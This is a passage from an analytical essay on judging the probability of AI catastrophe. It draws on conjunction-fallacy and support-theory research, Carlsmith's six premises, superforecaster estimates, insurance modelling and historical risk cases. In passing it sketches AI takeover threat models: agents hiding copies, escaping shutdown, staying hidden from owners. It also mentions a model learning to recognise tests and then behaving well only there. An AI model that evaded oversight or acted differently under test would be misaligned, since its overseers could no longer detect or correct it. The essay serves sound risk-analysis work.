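A motive has a similar effect. One group of students judged how likely it was that a businessman had killed an employee, and another group judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second group ranked the killing as more likely, although he could have had many other motives. In similar problems, a motive tended to raise the estimate when it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind at once. The idea that an AI might want power to prove theorems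 meets all these conditions for a newcomer.

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

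No analyst saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Those who saw the shorter one may not have thought of Poland, in which case part of the error was that they underestimated the probability of a suspension. Similarly, when someone finds an AI catastrophe more probable after reading a detailed scenario, the scenario may have corrected an earlier underestimate or created an overestimate.

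Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warn that using them to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies this point to futurists and asks how many details they attach to their predictions. A reader who remembers the pandemic and the robots in his and Soares's story of Sable may still give that one path too much weight.

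### Why unlisted dangers get too little weight

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published *Fault Trees*, a study of how people react when parts of such a diagram are missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the whole tree attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

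The researchers removed three named branches from a tree of reasons a car might not start, then showed it to a second group. The first group had blamed those three branches for 39% of failures, so the second group should have put 46.8% under "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, reports that the second group put only 14% there. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience put 21.5% under "other" when the right figure was 44.1%. People who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often. Splitting one branch into two made that branch seem more important. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't correct fully for what was missing.

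Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which is roughly how strong the case for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

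Listing the possibilities a description covers, or "unpacking" it, usually raises its total support. Suppose a reader gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 1 and "it doesn't" a support of 9, which makes the judged probability of catastrophe 10%. An author then lists four routes to catastrophe, and the reader gives each a support of 0.5. The total support for catastrophe is now 2, and its judged probability is 2/11, or about 18%, even if the reader already knew about all four routes. If someone unpacked the safe outcomes until their support also doubled, the judged probability of catastrophe would return to 10%.

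Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern when they asked hospital doctors at Stanford to diagnose a woman with abdominal pain. One group saw two named diagnoses and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. A second group saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

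In another test, four groups of doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of a different outcome for a man who had had a heart attack, such as dying in hospital or living more than ten years. Only one of the four outcomes could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students only whether the man would survive his stay in hospital, the estimates for survival and death added up to 99%. In later experiments, reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that even estimates for two complementary outcomes do not always add up to 100%, so the formula is only approximate.

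Readers who judge AI scenarios one at a time are in the position of the doctors in Tel Aviv. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. For a takeover story, that means also describing how engineers might find the agent's copies, how a customer's complaint might end the deployment early, or how a rival's system might expose the attack. *AI 2027* does some of this with its slowdown ending, but most takeover stories detail only the future in which people lose.

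### Chains and alternative routes

If a scenario needs six steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% per step the result is 53%, and at 70% it is 12%. Two people who disagree only slightly about each step can therefore reach very different probabilities for the whole scenario.

Alternative routes raise the total probability. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. But suppose all ten require the same event, which has a 1.1% chance, and each route has a 10/11 chance of succeeding if that event occurs. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the total is only about 1.1%, because the routes usually succeed or fail together.

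Many lists of ways AI could kill everyone resemble the second case. In a takeover story, pathogens, drones and attacks on power grids all require an AI system that seeks power and can survive attempts to stop it, so adding another weapon to the list barely changes the total probability. Gradual disempowerment adds more because it does not require a system that seeks power, though it also depends on very capable AI.

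A shared cause makes safeguards more likely to fail together. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables for several safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. If five safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. If there is also a 1% chance of a fire that disables all of them, the chance that all five fail is about a thousand times higher.

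People who expect catastrophe sometimes list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and multiply to get a 26% chance of survival. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that any one failure is enough for catastrophe, whereas the takeover chain assumes that breaking any one link prevents it. Deciding which assumption is right requires an account of the mechanism. For example, the takeover chain's assumption applies if one working cut-off is enough to stop the agent, because every cut-off would have to fail before it escaped. But if the agent can rebuild everything from one hidden copy, engineers have to find every copy, and missing one is enough for failure.

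Added detail can justify a higher credence in a broad claim, even though the detailed version must be less probable than the broad one. Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance to an AI agent staying hidden from its owners for a month, mainly because she can't see how it would do so. She then reads about a method that security engineers confirm would work. She might reasonably raise the 5% to 8% while giving that particular method only 1%. She would be wrong to give the method itself 8%, or to raise her estimate because the passage was gripping.

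### Carlsmith's estimate and its successors

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to do the same. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

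| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
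| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith never put much weight on his 5%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises.

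The two products differ by a factor of about 25, and the fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for that premise, their product would have been 1.7%. The fifth premise also has the least detailed mechanism. The last premise is a value judgment, so much of the gap over it may have nothing to do with forecasting.

These figures are now dated. Someone who thinks that recent AI agents have settled the first two premises would get about 10% from Carlsmith's other four numbers, but only 0.3% from the superforecasters'. Fast progress in AI therefore adds little to the overall probability unless a person already shared Carlsmith's view of the later steps.

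In the same project, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance, over a much longer period.

You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to that separate contest found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. This is a good reason to distrust superforecasters' predictions of what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to distrust their 5% for the fifth premise, which is mostly about how governments, companies and armies would respond.

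### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky argues that estimates of this kind tend to be far too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

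Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted in *The multiple stage fallacy*, is that an estimate for a later stage has to assume that all the earlier stages happened, and people find it hard to revise their picture of the world enough when they only imagine those stages happening. He also thinks people avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Some of the listed stages may also be unnecessary.

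An invented example shows how large the first error can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening. Otherwise, each step has a 40% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true should give the first step a 56.5% chance. Using that figure for all six steps gives a 3.3% chance of catastrophe, but the correct answer is 22%. Once five steps have happened, AI is almost certainly very hard to control, so the sixth step has a 93% chance.

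The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is nonetheless a theorem, so the errors are all in the numbers people put into it. Carlsmith made his estimates conditional and listed most of these biases himself. He also points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

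The superforecasters' answers slightly support the objection, since their overall estimate was higher than the product. But the median answers to six separate questions need not multiply to the median answer for the whole, so the difference could have arisen without any bias.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error. An author who lists many alternative routes and slightly overestimates each can make almost any outcome look probable. For example, twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one occurs, but if the true figure for each is 1%, the chance is 18%. Anyone who combines estimates for steps or routes should therefore also estimate the outcome directly. If the two results differ widely, at least one step or route should be rechecked.

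### The scenarios that nobody has listed

Risk analysts have had to deal with incomplete lists for decades. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear plants, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? They wrote the answer as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequence. One entry for the data-centre story might be an agent disabling hospitals' servers, with a 1% chance per year and 200 deaths. Because no list is complete, Kaplan and Garrick added a residual category for all the scenarios nobody had thought of.

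The residual needs a probability too, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will make it too small. An analyst who knows this could instead make the residual large enough to justify any total. In some fields, past experience limits how large it can plausibly be. If unlisted accidents were common at nuclear plants, thousands of reactor-years of operation would have revealed some of them. Experience with capable AI agents is much too short to provide a similar limit. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 63%, and the systems change so quickly that even this figure means little.

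Smaller incidents provide a better check on the residual because people can count them. I. J. Good developed a method, from an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a company had recorded 50 incidents with its AI agents, and five were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next would be of a new kind would be about 10%. This assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, and the share of surprises may be higher among catastrophes than among ordinary failures.

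When someone describes a new scenario, its probability should be subtracted from the residual, so the total should stay the same unless the description gives new evidence about the overall risk. An analyst whose total rises with every new scenario either made the residual too small at the start or is counting the same danger twice. The residual should also allow for unlisted safeguards and lucky accidents.

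Carlsmith added "a percentage point or two" to his 5% estimate to cover power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six of his premises. This residual is between a sixth and two-sevenths of his total, and he calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". If someone gives catastrophe a 50% chance but can account for only 5 percentage points with described scenarios, the residual is nine-tenths of their estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares do roughly this. It is not necessarily a mistake, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on a general argument.

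### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to shrink the residual. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. Each round would move some events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would be zero.

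The mathematics comes from insurance. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss over a period is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen once every 50 years on average and cost $100 billion each, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. To use the model, the underwriters need some idea of how large the losses could be, so Carpenter and colleagues want the stories first.

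This work is modelled on an exercise that the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program set for insurers in 2024. The exercise described a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It also gave the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. The insurers had to estimate their losses.

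In the passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote, however, the insurers assumed the bomb had gone off and estimated only the losses. The street corner and wind speed help them calculate damage, but an event that specific has a probability close to zero. An underwriter pricing an AI scenario should therefore estimate the probability of a broad class of events and use the detailed story only to estimate losses. For AI, the probability is also harder to estimate than the losses, because underwriters have no past claims to check their guesses against.

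Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their model that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. This makes sense, because people who have spent weeks on a story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues also want "thick" narratives, with many causes and possible countermeasures, and think that putting probabilities on structured stories would restrain both excessive pessimism and complacency. The Istanbul experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since adding a single clause more than tripled professional forecasters' estimates.

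The proposal could include a test for this effect. One group of underwriters would estimate an event's probability from a bare outline, and another would estimate it after reading the full narrative. If the second group's estimate was higher, the two groups could compare their reasons to find out whether the readers of the narrative had learned something new or had only found it vivid.

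## Whether demanding a mechanism hides real risks

Requiring a known mechanism before believing in a danger rules out some real dangers along with many that do not exist. People who expect an AI catastrophe tend to accuse sceptics of missing real dangers, and sceptics accuse them of believing in imaginary ones. The choice has practical consequences. OpenAI, for example, tracks a category of severe risk only if it can identify a causal pathway to the harm. Medicine and earth science offer examples of both mistakes, although people remember some kinds of example much better than others.

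### Claims that were true before anyone could explain them

By 1965 most experts believed that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody could say how smoke turns a healthy cell into a tumour. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in *The Environment and Disease*, explained why this belief was reasonable. Among British doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. The heaviest smokers died at 32 times the rate of non-smokers. Any other explanation required some feature of life so closely tied to how much people smoked that somebody should have noticed it. Thirty-six studies, using different methods, had found the same association.

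Hill listed nine things to consider before inferring causation. One was biological plausibility, but he was "convinced we cannot demand" it, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd that a ship's passenger might catch typhus from vermin on the bodies of the sick, though body lice do carry the disease.

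Doctors in 1965 had part of a mechanism for how smoking causes lung cancer. Hill gave weight to changes in the lining of smokers' airways and to substances in smoke that cause skin cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers did not show until 1996 that a chemical derived from smoke attaches to a tumour-suppressing gene at the points where lung tumours often have mutations.

Even less was known about the mechanism in Hill's example of a nickel refinery in South Wales. In ten years, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer and another 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses. National rates predicted one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from sinus cancer. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave hazard.

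Both of Hill's cases rest on deaths that had already happened, so they are little help in judging a risk that has neither a specified mechanism nor a record of past harm.

The ozone hole is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the harm before anyone observed it. In the early 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, as a growing source of chlorine in the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that ozone would fall by 5–9% over a century if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*). Three years later, British scientists reported that October ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by about 30%.

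Scientists had the general mechanism right, but nobody had foreseen how chlorine would destroy ozone over Antarctica. They expected the damage at an altitude of about 40 km, but it was happening in the lower stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is normally bound in compounds that do not react with ozone. In the Antarctic winter, however, the air cools below −80 °C and thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles convert those compounds into chlorine molecules, which the first spring sunlight splits apart. By early October the freed chlorine, and to a lesser extent bromine, has destroyed nearly all the ozone between about 16 and 20 km. Polar expeditions had reported such clouds around 1900, but nobody knew that they affected ozone.

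Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, while scientists were still debating the cause of the ozone hole. They could act then because limiting CFCs interrupts the first step, whatever happens later in the clouds. An analyst in 1982 who considered only the known route, and assigned no probability to Kaplan and Garrick's residual category, would have greatly underestimated the risk. This case is good evidence against demanding a complete causal route.

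The ozone case is weaker evidence for trusting general arguments. Chemists could test in a laboratory whether ultraviolet light breaks up CFCs and whether chlorine destroys ozone, but nobody can yet run a comparable test of the claim that training will give an AI system a lasting aim of gaining power.

Continental drift is the case people most often cite against demanding a mechanism. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, and pointed to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to move a continent, and most geologists rejected drift until the 1960s.

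The historian Naomi Oreskes disputes the usual explanation that geologists rejected continental drift because it lacked a mechanism. By about 1930 the geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that slow currents in the Earth's mantle could carry the continents. Oreskes argues that American geologists resisted mainly because drift conflicted with their ideas of good scientific method. Magnetic patterns on the sea floor later persuaded geologists, though they still disagreed about what drives the plates. If Oreskes is right, the missing mechanism was partly a respectable reason for rejecting a theory they already disliked. Sceptics of AI catastrophe could be doing the same, and so could believers who excuse a missing mechanism only in scenarios they already accept.

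### An implausible alarm and a plausible treatment

In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near high-current power lines. *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* (Savitz, 2021) reports that biophysicists and engineers often replied that such findings must be wrong because they contradicted well-established results in other fields. For example, physicists calculated that the fields would disturb a cell less than the random motion of its own molecules does.

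Savitz, who ran one of the follow-up studies, thinks this reply confuses two questions. If the association was spurious, the studies had to contain a flaw, such as bad measurement or a biased choice of children, and physics cannot show which. That is true, and investigators should look for the flaw. But Savitz also accepts that plausibility matters when judging causes overall. When a result has no possible mechanism, an undiscovered flaw becomes a better explanation.

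Public alarm faded as larger studies found little or no effect at ordinary exposures. A weak association between childhood leukaemia and the strongest household fields remains unexplained, so the alarm was probably, but not certainly, false. Those who demanded a mechanism seem to have reached the right answer early, though the larger studies did more to settle the question.

In the 1980s doctors made the opposite mistake with a mechanism that looked almost complete. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so many doctors prescribed them hoping to save lives.

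The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning on 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed extra beats as doctors expected, but they could also trigger a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, an activity missing from the doctors' account.

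A takeover story may similarly omit a counteracting process, such as defenders' use of the same technology. Plans for preventing takeover are just as prone to this kind of omission. A developer might train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests and assume that the danger has fallen too, when the model has only learned to recognise tests.

### Correcting for what people remember

The claims about smoking, the ozone hole and continental drift are famous because they were true. Suppose scientists raise 1,000 alarms without a known mechanism, and 20 of the dangers are real. If historians write about 15 of the real dangers and only 10 of the false alarms, a reader of those histories will think that 60% of such alarms are justified, when the true figure is 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a complete list of such alarms from which to calculate the real ones.

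The European Environment Agency published the nearest thing to such a list. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation of a health or environmental risk. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Their own list gives these totals:

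| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Harmless in one respect but not in others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution that would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Four false alarms is surprisingly few, given that most of the cases came from critics of regulation. However, the count depends heavily on the definitions. The MMR vaccine scare was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but it does not count here because no regulator acted on it. If all 32 disputed risks turned out to be harmless, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

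Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of this work, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, used criteria for a "real" risk that were too loose. In his view, the criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real because, for instance, they treat regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and claimed statistical associations as known causes. The objection is serious because the review requires much stronger evidence to declare a risk absent than to declare it present.

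Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that regulators ignored. A list of alleged false positives cannot establish that comparison. They also did not sort the cases by whether anyone knew a mechanism, so we cannot tell from their totals whether demanding one would have improved the decisions.

Saccharin and swine flu were both false positives. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism is apparently irrelevant to humans. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a swine flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Researchers had theories for why an epidemic should follow. One was that major epidemics came every 11 years, as the last three had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another was that dangerous strains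 returned after 60 or 70 years. Nobody knew of a new strain that had failed to cause a major epidemic.

President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports linking the vaccine to Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. As with the heart drugs, people trusted a plausible account more than it deserved.

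### Evidence of two kinds

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence of difference-making, meaning that the effect becomes more or less common when the cause changes, and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Each kind makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things may vary together only because a third causes both, and knowledge of mechanisms can help rule that out. A genuine mechanism may have no overall effect, or a harmful one, because another mechanism works against it, and only a comparison of outcomes, like the heart drug trial, will reveal that.

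Hill seems to have reasoned this way himself. *Protocol*, a plan for a systematic review of research on face masks, recounts how he led the first randomised controlled trial, which tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were good, but Hill did not think they established that the drug worked, because bacteria have mechanisms for becoming resistant to it.

Critics of the Russo–Williamson thesis reply that doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they work. Defenders answer that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that a strong enough association can provide that evidence. On this reading, the smoking and nickel cases fit the thesis easily, but the thesis requires much less than it first seemed to.

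Asking for more detail would not necessarily help, because plausible mechanisms are easy to write. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, observe that many medical researchers describe a possible mechanism at length, assuming that having one somehow reflects on the quality of their work.

The Russo–Williamson thesis, that establishing a causal claim requires evidence of both difference-making and a mechanism, helps sort the evidence on AI. For some early steps towards a takeover, researchers have both. When Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, its behaviour changed, and reinforcement learning offers a reasonable explanation. For the last steps, there is no evidence of difference-making, and there cannot be any until somebody has lost control of such a system. By this standard, nobody can establish in advance that advanced AI will cause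 a catastrophe, but people can still have a credence of 5% or 20% that it will.

How much a missing mechanism should lower a reader's credence in a danger depends on how likely researchers would be to have found the mechanism by now if the danger were real. Suppose the reader starts with a credence of 10%. In a mature science, there might be a 95% chance that researchers would know the mechanism of a real danger, and a 10% chance that they would have come up with a convincing one for an unreal danger. If nobody has described a convincing mechanism, the credence should fall to about 0.6%. In a young science, researchers might have only a 30% chance of knowing a real danger's mechanism, and the credence should fall only to about 8%.

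These invented figures help explain why the historical cases support different conclusions. Physicists understood weak electric and magnetic fields very well in 1979, so the lack of a mechanism counted heavily against the power-line alarm. When surgeons first noticed cancer among chimney sweeps in the eighteenth century, almost nobody understood the disease, so the lack of a mechanism counted for little. The later steps of an AI takeover depend on systems that nobody has built, so we should not expect anyone to describe them fully, even if the danger is real. The sceptic's argument is stronger when applied to the barriers, because networks, power supplies and police forces already exist and specialists know how they work.

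### What the chess analogy assumes

People who compare a superintelligent AI to a chess champion add that if they could predict its moves, they would be as clever as it is. But the prediction that a champion such as Magnus Carlsen will beat a beginner is safe because of a very long record. Chess players have ratings that summarise their past results, and under the Elo system a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score this share of the available points:

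expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player with a 400-point rating lead is expected to score about 91% of the available points. With a lead of 1,600, roughly the gap between Carlsen and a novice, the figure is 99.99%. The formula requires no knowledge of the moves, but it does assume that the future game will resemble past ones, with the same rules and the same pieces on each side.

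Unlike a chess game, a conflict between people and an AI system would have no fixed rules. People could refuse to take part, call in allies, use other AI systems or cut off the AI's electricity. The sides would also start with very different resources. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will still beat a beginner but will almost certainly lose to another grandmaster. Chess players have played enough such games to know roughly how much skill makes up for a missing queen, but nobody knows how much intelligence makes up for starting without an army, a power station or a body.

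The chess analogy also assumes a conflict. Carlsen wants to win, and under the rules he can win only if his opponent loses. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about whether an AI system would want something that requires people's defeat, and no comparison with chess can settle that disagreement.

Carlsen has also had more practice at chess than an AI would have at taking over the world. He has made his mistakes in thousands of earlier games. A reader commenting on an article by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, points out that there are no data on how to subjugate all of humanity at once, so an AI attempting it would make mistakes. An AI could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as hacking or persuasion, and might get more than one chance if nobody understood its first failure. But it could not rehearse the whole takeover against opponents who were really trying to stop it.

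Some of the conditions do hold. AI systems beat the best people at many well-defined tasks, and hacking a known type of network is a fairly well-defined task with a growing track record. Someone can reasonably predict that a much better hacker will get into a badly defended network, even if they can't say which flaw it will use. The inference gets weaker as the task becomes less like those with a track record, and it is weakest for "take over the world".

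The 80,000 Hours article argues from nuclear weapons instead of chess. Someone who watched the first nuclear test in July 1945 would have been right to worry, even though they would almost certainly have mispredicted how the danger would develop. They might have expected much wider use of the bomb in the Second World War, and they could not have foreseen a confrontation between India and Pakistan, because Pakistan did not yet exist.

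The comparison is a reason not to demand an exact story, but it is an imperfect match for AI. The nuclear test had already demonstrated the destructive step, and governments with a motive to use such weapons were at war. Nobody could predict the politics. With AI, the politics is the better-understood part, since companies and governments are visibly competing, while the motive and the destructive step are in doubt. The physicist Leo Szilard's position in 1933 is a closer match. He had realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, but nobody knew what a weapon would look like.

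### Who has to explain what

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to apply the demand for mechanisms to people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must think that one of the premises will fail, and should be able to say how. The paper describes four ways a premise could fail, which it calls survival stories, and raises a difficulty for each.

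In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to be a threat. But progress has been fast, and a great deal of money and talent is going into continuing it. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. But each country and company would gain by carrying on while the others stopped, and the ban would have to last for a very long time. An accident might persuade people to agree to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster helped end the use of airships, although road deaths have never led to a ban on cars.

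In the alignment story, powerful systems have no goal that requires our destruction, though they may be indifferent to us rather than benevolent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such systems would still compete with people for scarce resources and might resist human control. If some systems turned out to be indifferent and useless to their makers, companies would build others.

In the oversight story, people reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them. But small risks add up over the few thousand years the paper considers. A yearly risk that stays at 0.1% comes to 63% over a thousand years, while one that starts there and falls by a tenth every year comes to only about 1%. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to fluctuate, because new capabilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards for them.

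They treat the stories as four layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s is the chance that a layer works once the earlier ones have failed, then:

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Someone who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of holding gets a 6.25% risk that all of them fail. That risk is about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of holding, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least 75% to keep the risk at 5% or less.

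The framework makes survival look harder to explain than destruction because it treats destruction as the default. If all four layers fail, the world has a powerful system with a dangerous goal and no reliable overseer. The system might still fail, or people might recover from its first attack. The paper allows for additional survival stories but doesn't calculate their effect. If these other outcomes had a 50% chance once all four layers had failed, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25% to about 3%.

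Cappelen and colleagues are still right that a prediction of safety is a causal claim too. "Engineers will notice in time" is as vague as "the AI takes over" until somebody says what the engineers monitor, what warning signs they would see, and what they could do next. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this with their list of safeguards, but few people who dismiss the danger do as much. Optimists can also point out that most predicted catastrophes have not happened. But that record is mostly about technologies that do not plan or react to attempts to stop them, so it supports a low initial probability of AI catastrophe better than it supports near-certainty of safety.

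It makes more sense for the burden of explanation to depend on the strength of a claim than on which side makes it. Someone who puts the risk at 90% must be confident that nearly every barrier will fail, and someone who puts it at one in a million must be almost certain that some barrier will hold. Both need a detailed mechanism or a very good record. Someone who puts the risk between 1% and 20% has less to explain, but may still have to decide what to do.

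### When precaution is worth its cost

People can act on a danger that they think unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs C and would completely prevent a loss L that has probability p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, so the precaution pays when:

p > C / L

A $1 million safeguard that would prevent a $1 billion harm is worth buying if the probability of the harm is above 0.1%. If the safeguard would prevent only a fraction e of the loss, it is worth buying when p > C / (e × L), where p is the probability of the harm, C is the cost of the safeguard and L is the loss.

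Hill made a similar point without algebra. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little harm would follow if he was wrong. He would want fair evidence before replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a factory, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fats they enjoy. The same belief about causes could therefore justify one action and not another.

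The swine flu programme looked like a bargain by this rule. Hansen and Tickner put its planned cost at $135 million and the cost of the 1957 pandemic at $7 billion, so the threshold was about 2%. But spending, compensation and legal expenses came to roughly $225 million, and the vaccine reached only about a fifth of the population. If vaccinating that fifth had prevented a fifth of the loss, the threshold would have been about 16%, without counting the people the vaccine harmed.

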